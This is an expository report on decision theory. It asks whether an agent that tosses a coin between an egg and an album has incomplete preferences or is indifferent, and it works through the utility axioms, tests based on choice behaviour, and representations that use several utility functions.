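# Agents that toss a coin when forced to choose: incomplete preferences or a utility function in disguise?

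## The agent, the axioms and the example

Decision theory studies how agents choose, starting from their preferences, such as ranking X above Y. The standard theory assumes that an agent can compare any two options. If the agent also meets three further conditions, it can be described as maximising a single quantity, its utility. Some agents appear not to fit this theory. They have no preference between certain options until they have to choose, and then they toss a coin. Such an agent may have a real gap in its ordering of the options, or it may be an ordinary utility maximiser with an odd way of breaking ties or making up its mind.

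This report uses one example throughout. A is a Fabergé egg, and B is the agent's own long-lost wedding album. A+ is getting the egg and a dollar, and A- is getting the egg but handing over a dollar. The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A-, and it always chooses accordingly. But when it must choose between B and any one of A, A+ and A-, it tosses a fair coin.

Making an option slightly better, as the dollar does in A+, is *sweetening* it, and making it slightly worse is *souring* it. Oddly, the agent still tosses a coin after the egg is sweetened. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes people who have no preference between two items, prefer a slightly improved version of each item to the original, and still have no preference between the improved version of one and the plain version of the other. Hare calls this attitude insensitive to mild sweetening. A dollar does not settle the choice between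 egg and album, but a million dollars might. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) points out that defenders of incomplete preferences generally expect a large enough improvement to settle the choice.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

The usual starting point is *weak preference*. An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, if it ranks X at least as high as Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, logicians take this relation as basic mainly for convenience and derive other preference relations from it. For any pair, X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X can each hold or fail, so there are four possible cases.

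| X at least as high as Y? | Y at least as high as X? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X (X ≻ Y) |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y (Y ≻ X) |
| yes | yes | indifference (X ∼ Y) |
| no | no | preferential gap |

An agent is indifferent between two options when it has compared them and ranks them exactly equal. It has a *preferential gap* when it ranks neither at least as high as the other. Lederman calls such options incomparable. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, calls the gap ambivalence, by which he means a state of the chooser's mind, and his example is someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosophy professor. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued for parity, a relation between the values of the things themselves, alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good". The egg and the album could be on a par in Chang's sense even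 if a particular agent strongly preferred the egg.

If a theorist starts with strict preference instead, and defines indifference as the absence of strict preference in either direction, the last two rows of the table merge and no agent can have a gap. But the egg and the album still pose a problem. The agent would now count as indifferent between A+ and B and between B and A while strictly preferring A+ to A, so its indifference would not be transitive.

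A *completion* of an agent's preferences is a complete ranking that keeps all the agent's strict preferences and fills the gaps. If the agent has gaps between the album and each of the three versions of the egg, there are seven completions. All seven rank A+ above A and A above A-. The album can go above A+, between A+ and A, between A and A-, below A-, or level with any one of the three. One can recover the original preferences from the full set, because the agent strictly prefers one option to another when all seven completions rank them that way and lacks a preference where they disagree. Doody describes a family of theories built on this idea, with a utility function for each coherent way of extending the agent's ordering.

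An agent's preferences can have several formal completions whether or not the agent could ever arrive at one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness by how they might be resolved. In the first, there is exactly one resolution, because the agent already had a complete preference but had not thought enough to find it. For example, a week with the album on the table might show the agent that it had always cared more about the album. In the second, several resolutions are possible and it is undetermined which will come about. In the third, there is no resolution, because the agent cannot compare the advantages of the two options on a common scale. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

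### Four axioms and a theorem

The standard theory covers options with uncertain results as well as sure ones. A *lottery* is an option that yields given outcomes with given probabilities, which add up to 1. Getting the egg for certain is a lottery with one outcome, of probability 1. If X and Z are lotteries, pX + (1-p)Z is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. So ½A + ½B is an even chance of the egg or the album.

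An agent that tosses a fair coin between A and B gives itself the same chances as the lottery ½A + ½B. Its tossing doesn't show whether it would choose that lottery over the plain egg if offered both. Tossing is how the agent chooses between two options, while the lottery is itself an option, which the agent may or may not like.

In the middle of the last century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what has to be true of an agent's preferences over lotteries for a utility function to represent them. In the form that matters here there are four axioms:

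- Completeness. For any lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y or weakly prefers Y to X.
- Transitivity. If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Independence. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for any lottery Z and any probability p between 0 and 1 (excluding both ends) it strictly prefers pX + (1-p)Z to pY + (1-p)Z.
- Continuity. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly better than Y by its lights, and some other mixture of X and Z is strictly worse. Both mixtures must give X and Z some chance.

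Completeness rules out preferential gaps. Independence implies that since the agent prefers A+ to A, it should also prefer an even chance of A+ or the album to an even chance of A or the album, because the album is equally likely in both gambles. Continuity rules out options so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of them would outweigh everything else. Since the agent ranks A+ above A and A above A-, it must prefer a gamble between A+ and A- to a sure A when A+ is likely enough, and prefer the sure A when A- is likely enough.

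The theorem is that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if all four axioms hold. To represent the agent in this way is to find a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where each outcome's utility counts in proportion to its probability. Nothing in this requires that the agent calculate anything. The function belongs to the theorist's description.

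The "only if" half is the one relevant to the coin-tossing agent, because it implies that an agent with a utility function has complete preferences. Utilities are real numbers, and of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. So an agent with a utility function weakly prefers one of any two options to the other. If our agent really has a gap between the egg and the album, no utility function represents its preferences, however sensible the rest of them are.

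The theorem is a mathematical result about agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms. It doesn't establish whether an agent ought to satisfy them, or whether an agent that doesn't will come to harm. People who think such an agent will come to harm usually cite money pumps, which are sequences of offers that leave an agent with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had. Those arguments need premises that the theorem doesn't supply.

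Lederman quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Aumann thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, describes real life inaccurately but, unlike them, is hard to accept even as an ideal. Doody adds that decision theorists have, from the beginning, often assumed completeness for mathematical convenience without defending it as a requirement of rationality. People also manage without it in ordinary life. For example, someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

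Whether an agent's preferences are incomplete depends partly on what "preference" means. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the idea of "revealed" preference is still widely used. It makes gaps in preferences hard to find, because an agent offered an egg and an album ends up with one of them, and an observer can always record the result as a preference. Lederman notes that psychological preference is naturally taken to be incomplete, while revealed preference is not. The coin-tossing agent poses a problem for an observer who relies on choices alone, since it may take the other prize tomorrow.

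### Keeping and tossing

An agent that lacks a preference still has to do something. It can keep what it has, or it can pick at random.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, assume that the agent keeps what it has. In their model, the agent receives offers over time to move from its current state to another, and it accepts an offer if and only if it prefers the new state. Their example is two people who share a pizza and can each veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy below mushroom and the other ranks it above pepperoni. So if the pair has a mushroom pizza, it turns down anchovy, and if it has anchovy, it turns down pepperoni. Anchovy corresponds to the album, mushroom to the egg, and pepperoni to the egg plus a dollar. An agent that holds the egg therefore refuses the album, and one that holds the album refuses the egg even with the dollar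 added, so what the agent ends up with depends on what it started with.

The keeping rule applies only when the agent already owns one of the items. If an executor tells the agent to take either the egg or the album from an estate, and the agent owns neither, the rule doesn't determine which to take. This is the forced choice in which the agent tosses a coin. The tossing agent can also toss a coin for trades, by treating "hold the egg or swap it for the album" as another choice between A and B, in which case it swaps half the time.

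Keeping and tossing can lead to different outcomes. Suppose the agent starts with the egg (A), and a dealer offers the album (B) in exchange for it, then the egg with a dollar less (A-) in exchange for the album. A keeper turns down the album and stays with A. A tosser may accept both trades and end up with A-, which is the basic form of the money pump against incomplete preferences. If the second offer is A+ instead, the keeper again stays with A and misses a dollar it could have had by first taking the album, while the tosser sometimes gets it. So an objection to keeping may not apply to tossing, and vice versa.

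Much of the dispute about incomplete preferences arises because writers are thinking of agents that follow different rules. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has reason to complete them, but their agent keeps what it has when it has no preference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied, in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, with an agent that follows the Caprice Rule. If this agent sees that it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it makes at least the first trade, for the sake of the second. When the trades on offer don't form a money pump, it may still choose at random between options if it has no preference.

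Neither habit proves a gap, because an indifferent agent might also toss or keep. In Wentworth and Lorell's model, a utility maximiser may accept trades in both directions between two options of equal utility, or in neither. They think the difference has no practical importance, because an agent that wants a small incentive before it trades will behave in much the same way.

### Three versions of the coin-tossing agent

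"It tosses a coin" still does not fully describe the agent, because it leaves out what happens to the result. At least three agents fit the story of the egg and the album.

The *fresh toss* agent tosses a new coin at every forced choice and keeps no record of earlier tosses. The *remembered toss* agent records the result of its toss between two options, and from then on acts on that result and whatever follows from it. The *drawn ranking* agent randomly picks one complete ranking of all options at its first forced choice and follows that ranking from then on. Here is how the three might answer the same five questions.

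| Choice | Fresh toss | Remembered toss | Drawn ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A or B | B, by toss | B, by toss | B, after drawing B ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ A- |
| 2. A+ or B | B, by toss | A+, by toss | B, by the ranking |
| 3. A or B | A, by toss | B, from memory | B, by the ranking |
| 4. A- or B | A-, by toss | B, by implication | B, by the ranking |
| 5. A+ or A | A+, by preference | A+, by preference | A+, by preference |

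No ranking fits all the choices of the fresh toss agent. It chose the album over the egg and later chose the egg over the album. It also chose the album over A+ and then A- over the album, although it would never choose A- over A+ directly.

The remembered toss agent builds a ranking as it goes. The first toss puts the album above the egg. The agent already ranked the egg above A-, so the album must also be above A-, and the agent can make the fourth choice without a toss. The first toss doesn't settle the second choice, because A+ and the album are both above the plain egg but not yet ranked against each other. The second toss puts A+ on top, which completes the ranking A+ ≻ B ≻ A ≻ A-. The order of the questions affects the result. If the choice between A+ and the album had come first and the album had won, that single toss would have put the album above all three versions of the egg.

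The agent that draws a ranking settles every comparison at its first choice, including those it has not yet faced. In the table, it happened to draw a ranking with the album at the top. If it had drawn A+ ≻ B ≻ A ≻ A- instead, its column would be identical to that of the remembered toss agent, and nobody could use these five choices to tell the two agents apart.

Before the first forced choice, the three agents have the same strict preferences, and each would report no preference between the egg and the album. After that choice, they differ. The version of the agent determines whether there is a gap in the ordering, whether a dealer can make the agent lose, and whether it would gain by settling its preferences in advance.

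### Four readings of the toss

The toss has four competing interpretations. The agent may be indifferent, valuing the egg and the album equally and using the coin to break the tie, though in that case adding one dollar to either option should have been enough to break it. It may have a preferential gap, so that completeness fails and the coin settles a choice that the agent's preferences don't. Its complete ranking may be undetermined until the toss, in which case the coin selects a utility function that the agent then maximises. Or it may strictly prefer an even chance of egg or album to having either for certain, which an agent that satisfies all four axioms cannot do.

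## The view that the toss shows indifference

### Preference as a disposition to choose

Suppose that preferring the egg to the album just means being disposed to take the egg when offered both. An executor could then find out what the agent prefers by making the same offer many times. The agent will reliably take the egg, reliably take the album, or do neither. If it does neither, it is indifferent, because that is what "indifferent" means on this account. No other pattern of behaviour remains that could count as a preferential gap, so any agent that has to choose has complete preferences.

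Collins, in *Economic foundation exercises*, applies this reasoning to someone who would need a whole day to read the fine print of two plans. This person might flip a coin, spend the day studying the plans, or skip the work and read a book. Collins counts all three as consistent with complete preferences, since studying the plans and doing something else are just extra options. If the person had to pick a plan and was happy to flip a coin, Collins writes, "that would suggest indifference".

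The argument comes from revealed-preference theory. In *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, Danan (2006) separates an agent's behavioural preferences (what it would select if it had to) from its cognitive preferences (which options it likes at least as much as others). Economists generally consider completeness innocuous for behavioural preferences, because it requires only that the agent could face a choice between any two options. They often find it restrictive for cognitive preferences, because it requires that the agent can always reach a judgement. But many economic models treat the two kinds of preference as one, and the usual approach also assumes that an indifferent agent will be seen randomising. Under those assumptions, an agent that tosses a coin between the egg and the album shows that it finds each acceptable and is therefore indifferent.

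Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, write that theorists have often defended completeness by saying that "people, in the end, make choices". They don't accept this defence themselves, since a comparison can remain unresolved when the options are obscure or the agent lacks time to think. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls the underlying problem decisional inescapability, meaning that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. An agent that leaves with the album may have taken it only because the executor wanted an answer.

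Someone who holds the indifference view can reply that the theory is about what agents will take, not about unfinished judgements, and that a gap that never affects what an agent takes makes no difference to any prediction. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the classic foundation for expected utility with subjective probabilities, found another way to get completeness. As Blume and colleagues recount, he discussed how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness and then chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete as a matter of logic, because no agent can strictly prefer the egg to the album and also the album to the egg, so at least one of them is not preferred to the other.

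The view fits the fresh toss agent most easily, because that agent never comes to choose one option reliably. The remembered toss agent counts as indifferent between the egg and the album until its first toss, and then prefers whichever won. This shift is not odd if preferences are dispositions, since dispositions can change.

### Choosing between equals

Philosophers discussed choices between equals long before revealed-preference theory. The best-known case is Buridan's ass, which stands hungry between two equally attractive bales of hay. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, notes that al-Ghazali had earlier described a man between two equally appetising dates and concluded that people must be able to differentiate between similar things. Spinoza thought it irrational to regard two options as truly equal. Leibniz thought a decision without a preference would violate the principle that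 everything has a sufficient reason.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser named this capacity in a 1977 paper called "Picking and Choosing". Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition, on which people *choose* when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and *pick* when there are no such differences. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's standard example was a shopper who takes one of many identical cans of soup from a supermarket shelf without any reason for taking that one.

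Picking explains how an indifferent agent avoids starving, but Champagne objects that "indifference" still doesn't explain why the shopper took one can rather than another. For the coin-tossing agent, the coin explains the choice. *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes a coin toss from picking, in which the agent falls back on some causal process unrelated to reasons. In both cases, the agent's preferences don't select a single option.

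The economist Murray Rothbard went further than Leibniz. *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference* quotes his claim that a person who is really indifferent "cannot and will not choose", so that no action can demonstrate indifference. If he is right, tossing a coin can't demonstrate it either. But the coin-tossing agent still ends up with the egg or the album, without having selected it because of a preference. Someone who thinks the agent is indifferent can accept Rothbard's use of "choose" and say that the agent "picks" instead.

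The choice between the egg and the album may not be like a choice between two cans of soup. The philosopher Mark Balaguer distinguishes Buridan cases, where the options are identical, from "torn" decisions, such as one between a can of soup and a banana. Champagne considers this distinction unnecessary, because utility is abstract enough to cover any kind of option, and one can adjust the options until they have equal utility. The indifference view requires such a point of equality, but the coin-tossing agent has no single one, since it tosses with or without the extra dollar.

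Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that in rational choice theory no choice is difficult in principle, because if the aim is to maximise some value, the only possible difficulty is calculation. The indifference view would then also have the awkward consequence that a person who still agonises over the egg and the album after learning everything relevant about them is in the same position as the shopper, only with more at stake. A defender can accept this and say that the agony is real but is not part of the person's preferences.

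### When absence of preference gives a utility function

Theorists can safely treat every toss as a tie under one condition: having no preference must be transitive. That is, if the agent has no preference between X and Y and none between Y and Z, it has none between X and Z. The options then fall into level classes, and the classes can carry utilities. The proof below follows the second step of the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*

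Suppose an agent has transitive strict preferences over a finite set of options, and if it strictly prefers one option to another, it does not also strictly prefer the second to the first. Two options are *level* if the agent strictly prefers neither. Suppose also that being level is transitive.

1. Start with each option in a class of its own. Merge two classes whenever the agent has no preference between any member of one and any member of the other, and continue until no more mergers are possible. All the members of a class are now level with one another, and between any two classes there is at least one strict preference.
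2. Let S and T be two of these classes, and suppose the agent prefers x in S to y in T. Let x′ be any other member of S. If x′ were level with y, then x, being level with x′, would also be level with y, which it isn't. So the agent has a strict preference between x′ and y.
3. This preference must favour x′. If the agent preferred y to x′, then, since it prefers x to y, it would prefer x to x′, although these two are level. The same reasoning applies to any other member of T. The agent therefore prefers every member of S to every member of T.
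4. Rank S above T. Of any two classes, exactly one now ranks above the other, and the ranking contains no cycles because the agent's strict preferences contain none. So the classes form a single line from worst to best.
5. Number the classes from the bottom, and let u(x) be the number of the class that contains x. The agent strictly prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y), and x and y are level exactly when u(x) = u(y).

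For example, an agent might toss a coin between the egg and the album but always take A+ over the album and the album over A-. Its classes are {A-}, {A, B} and {A+}, with utilities 1, 2 and 3. This agent is indifferent between the egg and the album, and its toss only breaks a tie.

The function u is *ordinal*, which means only the order of the numbers matters. Utilities of 1, 2 and 300 would represent the same agent as well as 1, 2 and 3. Expected utility also requires independence and continuity.

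Mathematicians call a strict preference relation of this sort a *strict weak order*. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006), in *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds*, call it a weak order and define it by two properties. It is asymmetric, meaning that the agent never prefers x to y and also y to x. It is also negatively transitive, meaning that if the agent doesn't prefer x to y and doesn't prefer y to z, it doesn't prefer x to z. Negative transitivity is the same as the transitivity of Savage's "is not preferred to". Savage gets completeness without a further assumption, but he still has to assume transitivity.

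The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If u(x) ≤ u(y) and u(y) ≤ u(z), then u(x) ≤ u(z), so any preferences that a utility function represents must be negatively transitive.

The result also holds for infinitely many classes if they can be listed. The classes on the list get the weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the utility of an option is the sum of the weights of all the classes below its own. A higher class has more classes below it, so it gets a larger sum. With too many classes to list, though, even an agent that is never in doubt may have no utility function. Aleskerov and colleagues give an example that goes back at least to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. In terms of prizes, the agent always wants more gold, however small the difference, and cares about the album only when the amounts of gold are equal. For every possible amount of gold, the utility with the album would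 have to exceed the utility without it, and the intervals between these pairs of utilities could not overlap. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more amounts of gold than fractions. This agent never tosses a coin, so gaps in its preferences can't explain why it has no utility function.

### Where the egg and the album break the condition

The coin-tossing agent doesn't meet this condition. If every toss showed indifference, A+ and A would both have the same utility as B. But the agent prefers A+ to A because of the extra dollar, so u(A+) must be greater than u(A).

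Applying the proof to this agent also shows where it fails. Merging the egg with the album in step 1 gives the classes {A+}, {A, B} and {A-}, and no further merger is possible. A+ and B are now in different classes although the agent has no preference between them, which step 2 rules out. Merging the album with A+ first would have given {A+, B}, {A} and {A-} instead, and merging it with A- would have given a third arrangement. The agent's choices give no reason to pick one of these arrangements over the others.

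*Why Not Subagents?* calls an agent's preferences *strongly incomplete* when the agent strictly prefers one option to another but has no strict preference between either of them and a third. Without such a triple, the agent's choices fit a utility function, even if the agent would say its preferences have gaps. So if the album only ever appears alongside one version of the egg, an auction house could record the agent as indifferent between them without making any mistakes.

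A defender of completeness can give up transitivity. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh shows that the same preferences over A, A+ and B can be used to argue against either axiom. The usual argument assumes transitivity and concludes that the agent is not indifferent between A and B, so completeness fails. Someone who assumes completeness can instead conclude that the agent is indifferent between them and that transitivity fails. Raleigh concludes that the example by itself gives no reason to keep one axiom over the other.

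He is right about the logic. Anyone who defines indifference as the absence of a reliable choice makes completeness true by definition, and so has to give up transitivity. There may be independent reasons to give it up, such as an agent's inability to detect very small differences. But a utility function needs both axioms, so keeping completeness this way doesn't turn the coin-tossing agent into a utility maximiser.

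Raleigh also describes an orthodox response, which is to deny that a fully rational agent would have these preferences. The philosopher Donald Regan held that such an agent should conclude only that it is uncertain how the options compare. That would keep both axioms, but the toss would then show uncertainty rather than indifference.

### Indifference that fits any behaviour

If a theorist may call an agent indifferent whenever this is convenient, no behaviour can count as irrational, because an agent that is indifferent between all options can do anything without going against its preferences. Danan gives the example of an agent that chooses between bundles of two goods. It takes the bundle with the larger total and, when the totals are equal, the one with more of the first good. Its tastes may match its behaviour exactly, or it may care only about the total and use the first good to break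 ties, or it may care about nothing and choose out of habit. Likewise, if the coin-tossing agent swaps the egg for the album and the album for A-, a theorist could say that it never cared about the dollar.

Danan replies by limiting how much indifference a theorist may assume. Danan assumes that the agent always takes what it strictly prefers, that its tastes don't change abruptly when options change very slightly, and that for every option there is a very similar one it strictly prefers. Given these assumptions, only one set of tastes fits the agent's behaviour, and the agent that chooses between bundles cares only about the total.

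Danan's theorem makes precise a test that Savage had suggested informally. If an agent is indifferent between the egg and the album, adding a cent to either should make it choose that one. If it strictly prefers the egg, a small enough bonus on the album should not change its choice. The test can detect indifference even in an agent that never tosses a coin. An agent that takes the egg every time, but switches to the album as soon as someone adds a cent to it, was indifferent all along and took the egg out of habit.

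This answers the charge that "indifference" is an empty label, but the coin-tossing agent fails the test. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle its choice, and adding a cent presumably wouldn't either. Danan's assumptions imply thin indifference curves, meaning that an agent cannot be indifferent between one option and a whole range of slightly better and slightly worse versions of another. Giving up transitivity doesn't avoid this result, because Danan's theorem doesn't assume it. So no complete set of tastes that meets these assumptions fits the agent's behaviour. However, the theorem can't establish that the agent has a gap in its tastes, because it assumes that tastes are complete.

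## The view that the toss marks a gap

If the agent's preferences need not be complete, another possible explanation for the toss is that the agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

### The argument from small improvements

Suppose the agent were indifferent between the egg (A) and the album (B), so that A ≽ B and B ≽ A. It strictly prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to A, so by transitivity A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the strict preference for A+ over A. An indifferent agent would therefore strictly prefer A+ to B and take it every time. The coin-tossing agent takes A+ only half the time, so it isn't indifferent. It also doesn't strictly prefer the egg or the album, since it would then take that one reliably. Of the four possible attitudes, only the preferential gap is left.

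The argument has two premises that an opponent can reject. One is transitivity, and Raleigh shows that the example alone doesn't justify it. The other is that the agent always acts on its strict preferences. An agent that prefers A+ to the album but fails to notice the difference would also toss a coin.

Savage used a small bonus to tell indifference from strict preference, and he allowed no third result. Robert Aumann allowed one in 1962 by dropping completeness and keeping the rest of expected utility theory. In the 1980s the philosopher Joseph Raz applied the same pattern to the values of things. He called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some third option is, or could be, better than one of them but not better than the other. The egg with a dollar is such a third option.

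Ruth Chang agrees that such cases rule out "better", "worse" and "equally good", but thinks the options may be on a par, and so still comparable. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, describes parity as a judgement the agent makes about the two options, whereas with true incommensurability the agent is unable or unwilling to compare them. An incomplete preference relation can model either case, so an observer can't tell from the toss alone which one applies.

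Elliott Thornley uses the example of the egg and the album to argue against the claim that any agent forced to choose must have complete preferences. A forced choice shows only that the agent will take something. An indifferent agent responds to every sweetening and souring, however small, while an agent with a gap fails to respond to some of them. If the premises hold, an agent that still tosses the coin after a dollar is added to one option has a gap. If the dollar settles the choice, the agent may still have a gap too small for a dollar to reveal, and the observer would have to try again with a cent.

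### Defining indecisiveness by choices

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, challenge the common belief among economists that the preferences an agent reveals by choosing must be complete. Their definition compares how the agent treats two options when others are also available. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, restate it for two options x and y in some set, with no strict preference between them.

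- The agent is *indifferent* between x and y if, for every option z in the set, it strictly prefers x to z exactly when it strictly prefers y to z, and it strictly prefers z to x exactly when it strictly prefers z to y.
- The agent is *indecisive* between x and y if this fails for at least one z.

An observer can apply the definition by watching choices between two options, because the agent strictly prefers x to y if it never takes y when offered both. For the egg and the album, z can be A+. The agent strictly prefers A+ to the egg but not to the album, so it is indecisive between the egg and the album. For A+ and the album, z can be the plain egg. Two identical cans of soup have no such z, because anything the shopper prefers to one, she also prefers to the other.

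The result depends on which options are in the set. If it contains only the egg and the album, there is no z to distinguish them, so the agent counts as indifferent under the definition.

Eliaz and Ok also consider larger menus, where the standard theory of choice imposes the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Call an option acceptable from a menu if the agent is sometimes willing to take it from that menu. The axiom requires x to be acceptable from a menu containing it if *some* option y is acceptable from that menu and x is acceptable from another menu containing y.

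The coin-tossing agent violates this axiom when offered the plain egg (A), A+ and the album (B) together. It tosses between A+ and the album, and never takes the plain egg because A+ is available. But the agent is willing to take the plain egg when the only other option is the album, and it is willing to take the album from the larger menu, so the axiom requires it to be willing to take the plain egg from that menu too.

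Eliaz and Ok weaken the axiom by changing "some" to "every". The agent has never been willing to take A when A+ was available, so the weaker axiom doesn't require it to accept A. They show that an agent satisfies this axiom if it accepts an option exactly when it strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to that option, with indifference and indecisiveness defined as above.

### Which random choices fit a gap

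Ok and Tserenjigmid extend this work to agents that choose at random. They use three conditions on what the agent sometimes takes:

1. If the agent sometimes takes x from a menu, it sometimes takes x from any smaller menu that still contains x.
2. If the agent sometimes takes x over y, and sometimes takes y from a larger menu containing x, then it sometimes takes x from that menu too.
3. If the agent sometimes takes x over each of the options that it sometimes takes from a menu containing x, then it sometimes takes x from that menu too.

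An agent's random choices can come from indifference alone if and only if they meet conditions 1 and 2. They can come from a lack of strict preference, which includes indifference and indecisiveness, if and only if they meet conditions 1 and 3. The coin-tossing agent's choices meet 1 and 3. They fail 2 because the agent sometimes takes the egg over the album and sometimes takes the album from the menu of three, but never takes the egg from that menu.

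Here is how five kinds of behaviour fare, with three options x, y and z.

| Behaviour | Can come from indifference? | Can come from a lack of strict preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses between x and y, and always takes either over z | yes | yes |
| Takes x over y 99 times in 100, and always takes either over z | yes | yes |
| Tosses between x and y and between x and z, always takes y over z, and tosses between x and y when offered all three | no | yes |
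| Usually takes the best option on the menu and sometimes the second best, but never the third | no | no |
| Sometimes takes x over y and over z, but never takes x when offered all three | no | no |

The third row describes the coin-tossing agent, where x is the album, y is A+ and z is the plain egg. A random utility model, in which the agent draws a utility function for each choice, can produce the last row if x ranks second under every function the agent might draw.

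The second row shows that the conditions distinguish only between options the agent sometimes takes and options it never takes. An agent that takes x 99 times in 100 probably prefers x and occasionally slips, but it still passes the test for indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat the conditions as necessary for each explanation but not sufficient. Failing condition 2 is strong evidence against indifference, but meeting condition 3 shows only that the agent could be indecisive.

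They also consider agents that experiment. Such an agent has a complete ranking but sometimes tries a lower-ranked option, though less often than a higher-ranked one. Under their definition, an agent that takes each of two options exactly half the time ranks them equally. Because our agent tosses a fair coin, it would therefore rank the album equal to both A and A+. But it never takes A when A+ is available, so it would also rank A+ above A. No complete ranking can satisfy all three comparisons, so experimentation doesn't explain the toss.

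These tests work best on the fresh toss agent, because the observer can offer it the same menu many times. The remembered toss agent tosses at most once for each pair, so an observer who arrives after all its tosses will see only a complete ranking.

### An agent with several utility functions

If the agent has a gap, no single utility function represents its preferences, but a set of functions can. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern mentioned in 1944 that a theory without completeness would need a many-dimensional concept of utility, and left the details aside. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) worked them out in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. In their representation, the agent has a set of utility functions, and

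X ≽ Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as much expected utility as Y.

The set can have just two functions, for example:

| | A- | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| u₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

On both functions, A+ scores higher than A and A higher than A-, so the agent strictly prefers each to the next. The egg scores higher than the album on u₁ (4 against 2) but lower on u₂ (1 against 4), so the agent weakly prefers neither. The same is true of A+ and the album, and of A- and the album. A large enough sweetener does settle the choice. If each further dollar adds 1 to both scores, there is still a gap between the album and the egg with two dollars. With three dollars, the egg scores 7 and 4 against the album's 2 and 4, so the agent takes the egg.

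This agent violates completeness, as the egg and the album show. The other axioms can be checked one at a time.

- Transitivity holds. If both functions give X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then both give X at least as much as Z.
- Independence holds. Mixing X and Y with the same Z multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p, because u(pX + (1-p)Z) - u(pY + (1-p)Z) = p(u(X) - u(Y)). Since p is positive, the sign of the difference stays the same for both functions, and so does the agent's preference.
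- Continuity holds in the form that Dubra and colleagues use. Suppose that one sequence of lotteries approaches X, another approaches Y, and the agent weakly prefers each lottery in the first sequence to its counterpart in the second. Then the agent weakly prefers X to Y. The expected utilities approach their limits along with the lotteries, and a "greater than or equal to" relation between them carries over to the limits.

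Whether the agent gives up only completeness depends on the form of continuity. The version given earlier with the other three von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concerns strict preferences, while another version concerns limits. The two are equivalent when preferences are complete, the other axioms hold and there are finitely many outcomes, but not when preferences have gaps. Let G be the gamble ⅔A+ + ⅓B, which has expected utilities of 4 and 2⅔. The agent strictly prefers G to A, because they have equal u₁ and G has higher u₂. It also strictly prefers A to A-. The strict-preference version therefore requires some mixture of G and A- that the agent strictly prefers to A. But if G has probability p in the mixture, the mixture's u₁ is 4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p, which is less than A's 4 unless p is 1. The agent therefore violates the strict-preference version as well as completeness, but gives up only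 completeness if continuity concerns limits.

Dubra and colleagues also prove the converse. If an agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity (as they define it), a set of utility functions represents them, as long as the space of prizes is compact, which any finite list of prizes is. The geometry in Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* helps explain why. Because of independence, the agent's preference between two lotteries depends only on the differences between the probabilities they give each prize.

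With the three prizes A, A+ and B, let s be the probability added to A+ and t the probability added to B, with s + t taken from A. A negative number means that the prize loses probability. In the example, the agent weakly prefers the new lottery when

s - 2t ≥ 0 and s + 3t ≥ 0.

The first inequality comes from u₁ and the second from u₂. On a graph with s and t as axes, the acceptable changes form a wedge with two straight edges, one for each function. Replacing the egg with the album is the change s = 0, t = 1, which violates the first inequality, and the reverse change violates the second. Neither change lies in the wedge, so there is a gap in the agent's preferences between the egg and the album. If the agent's preferences were complete, the wedge would be a half-plane with one straight edge, and one utility function would be enough.

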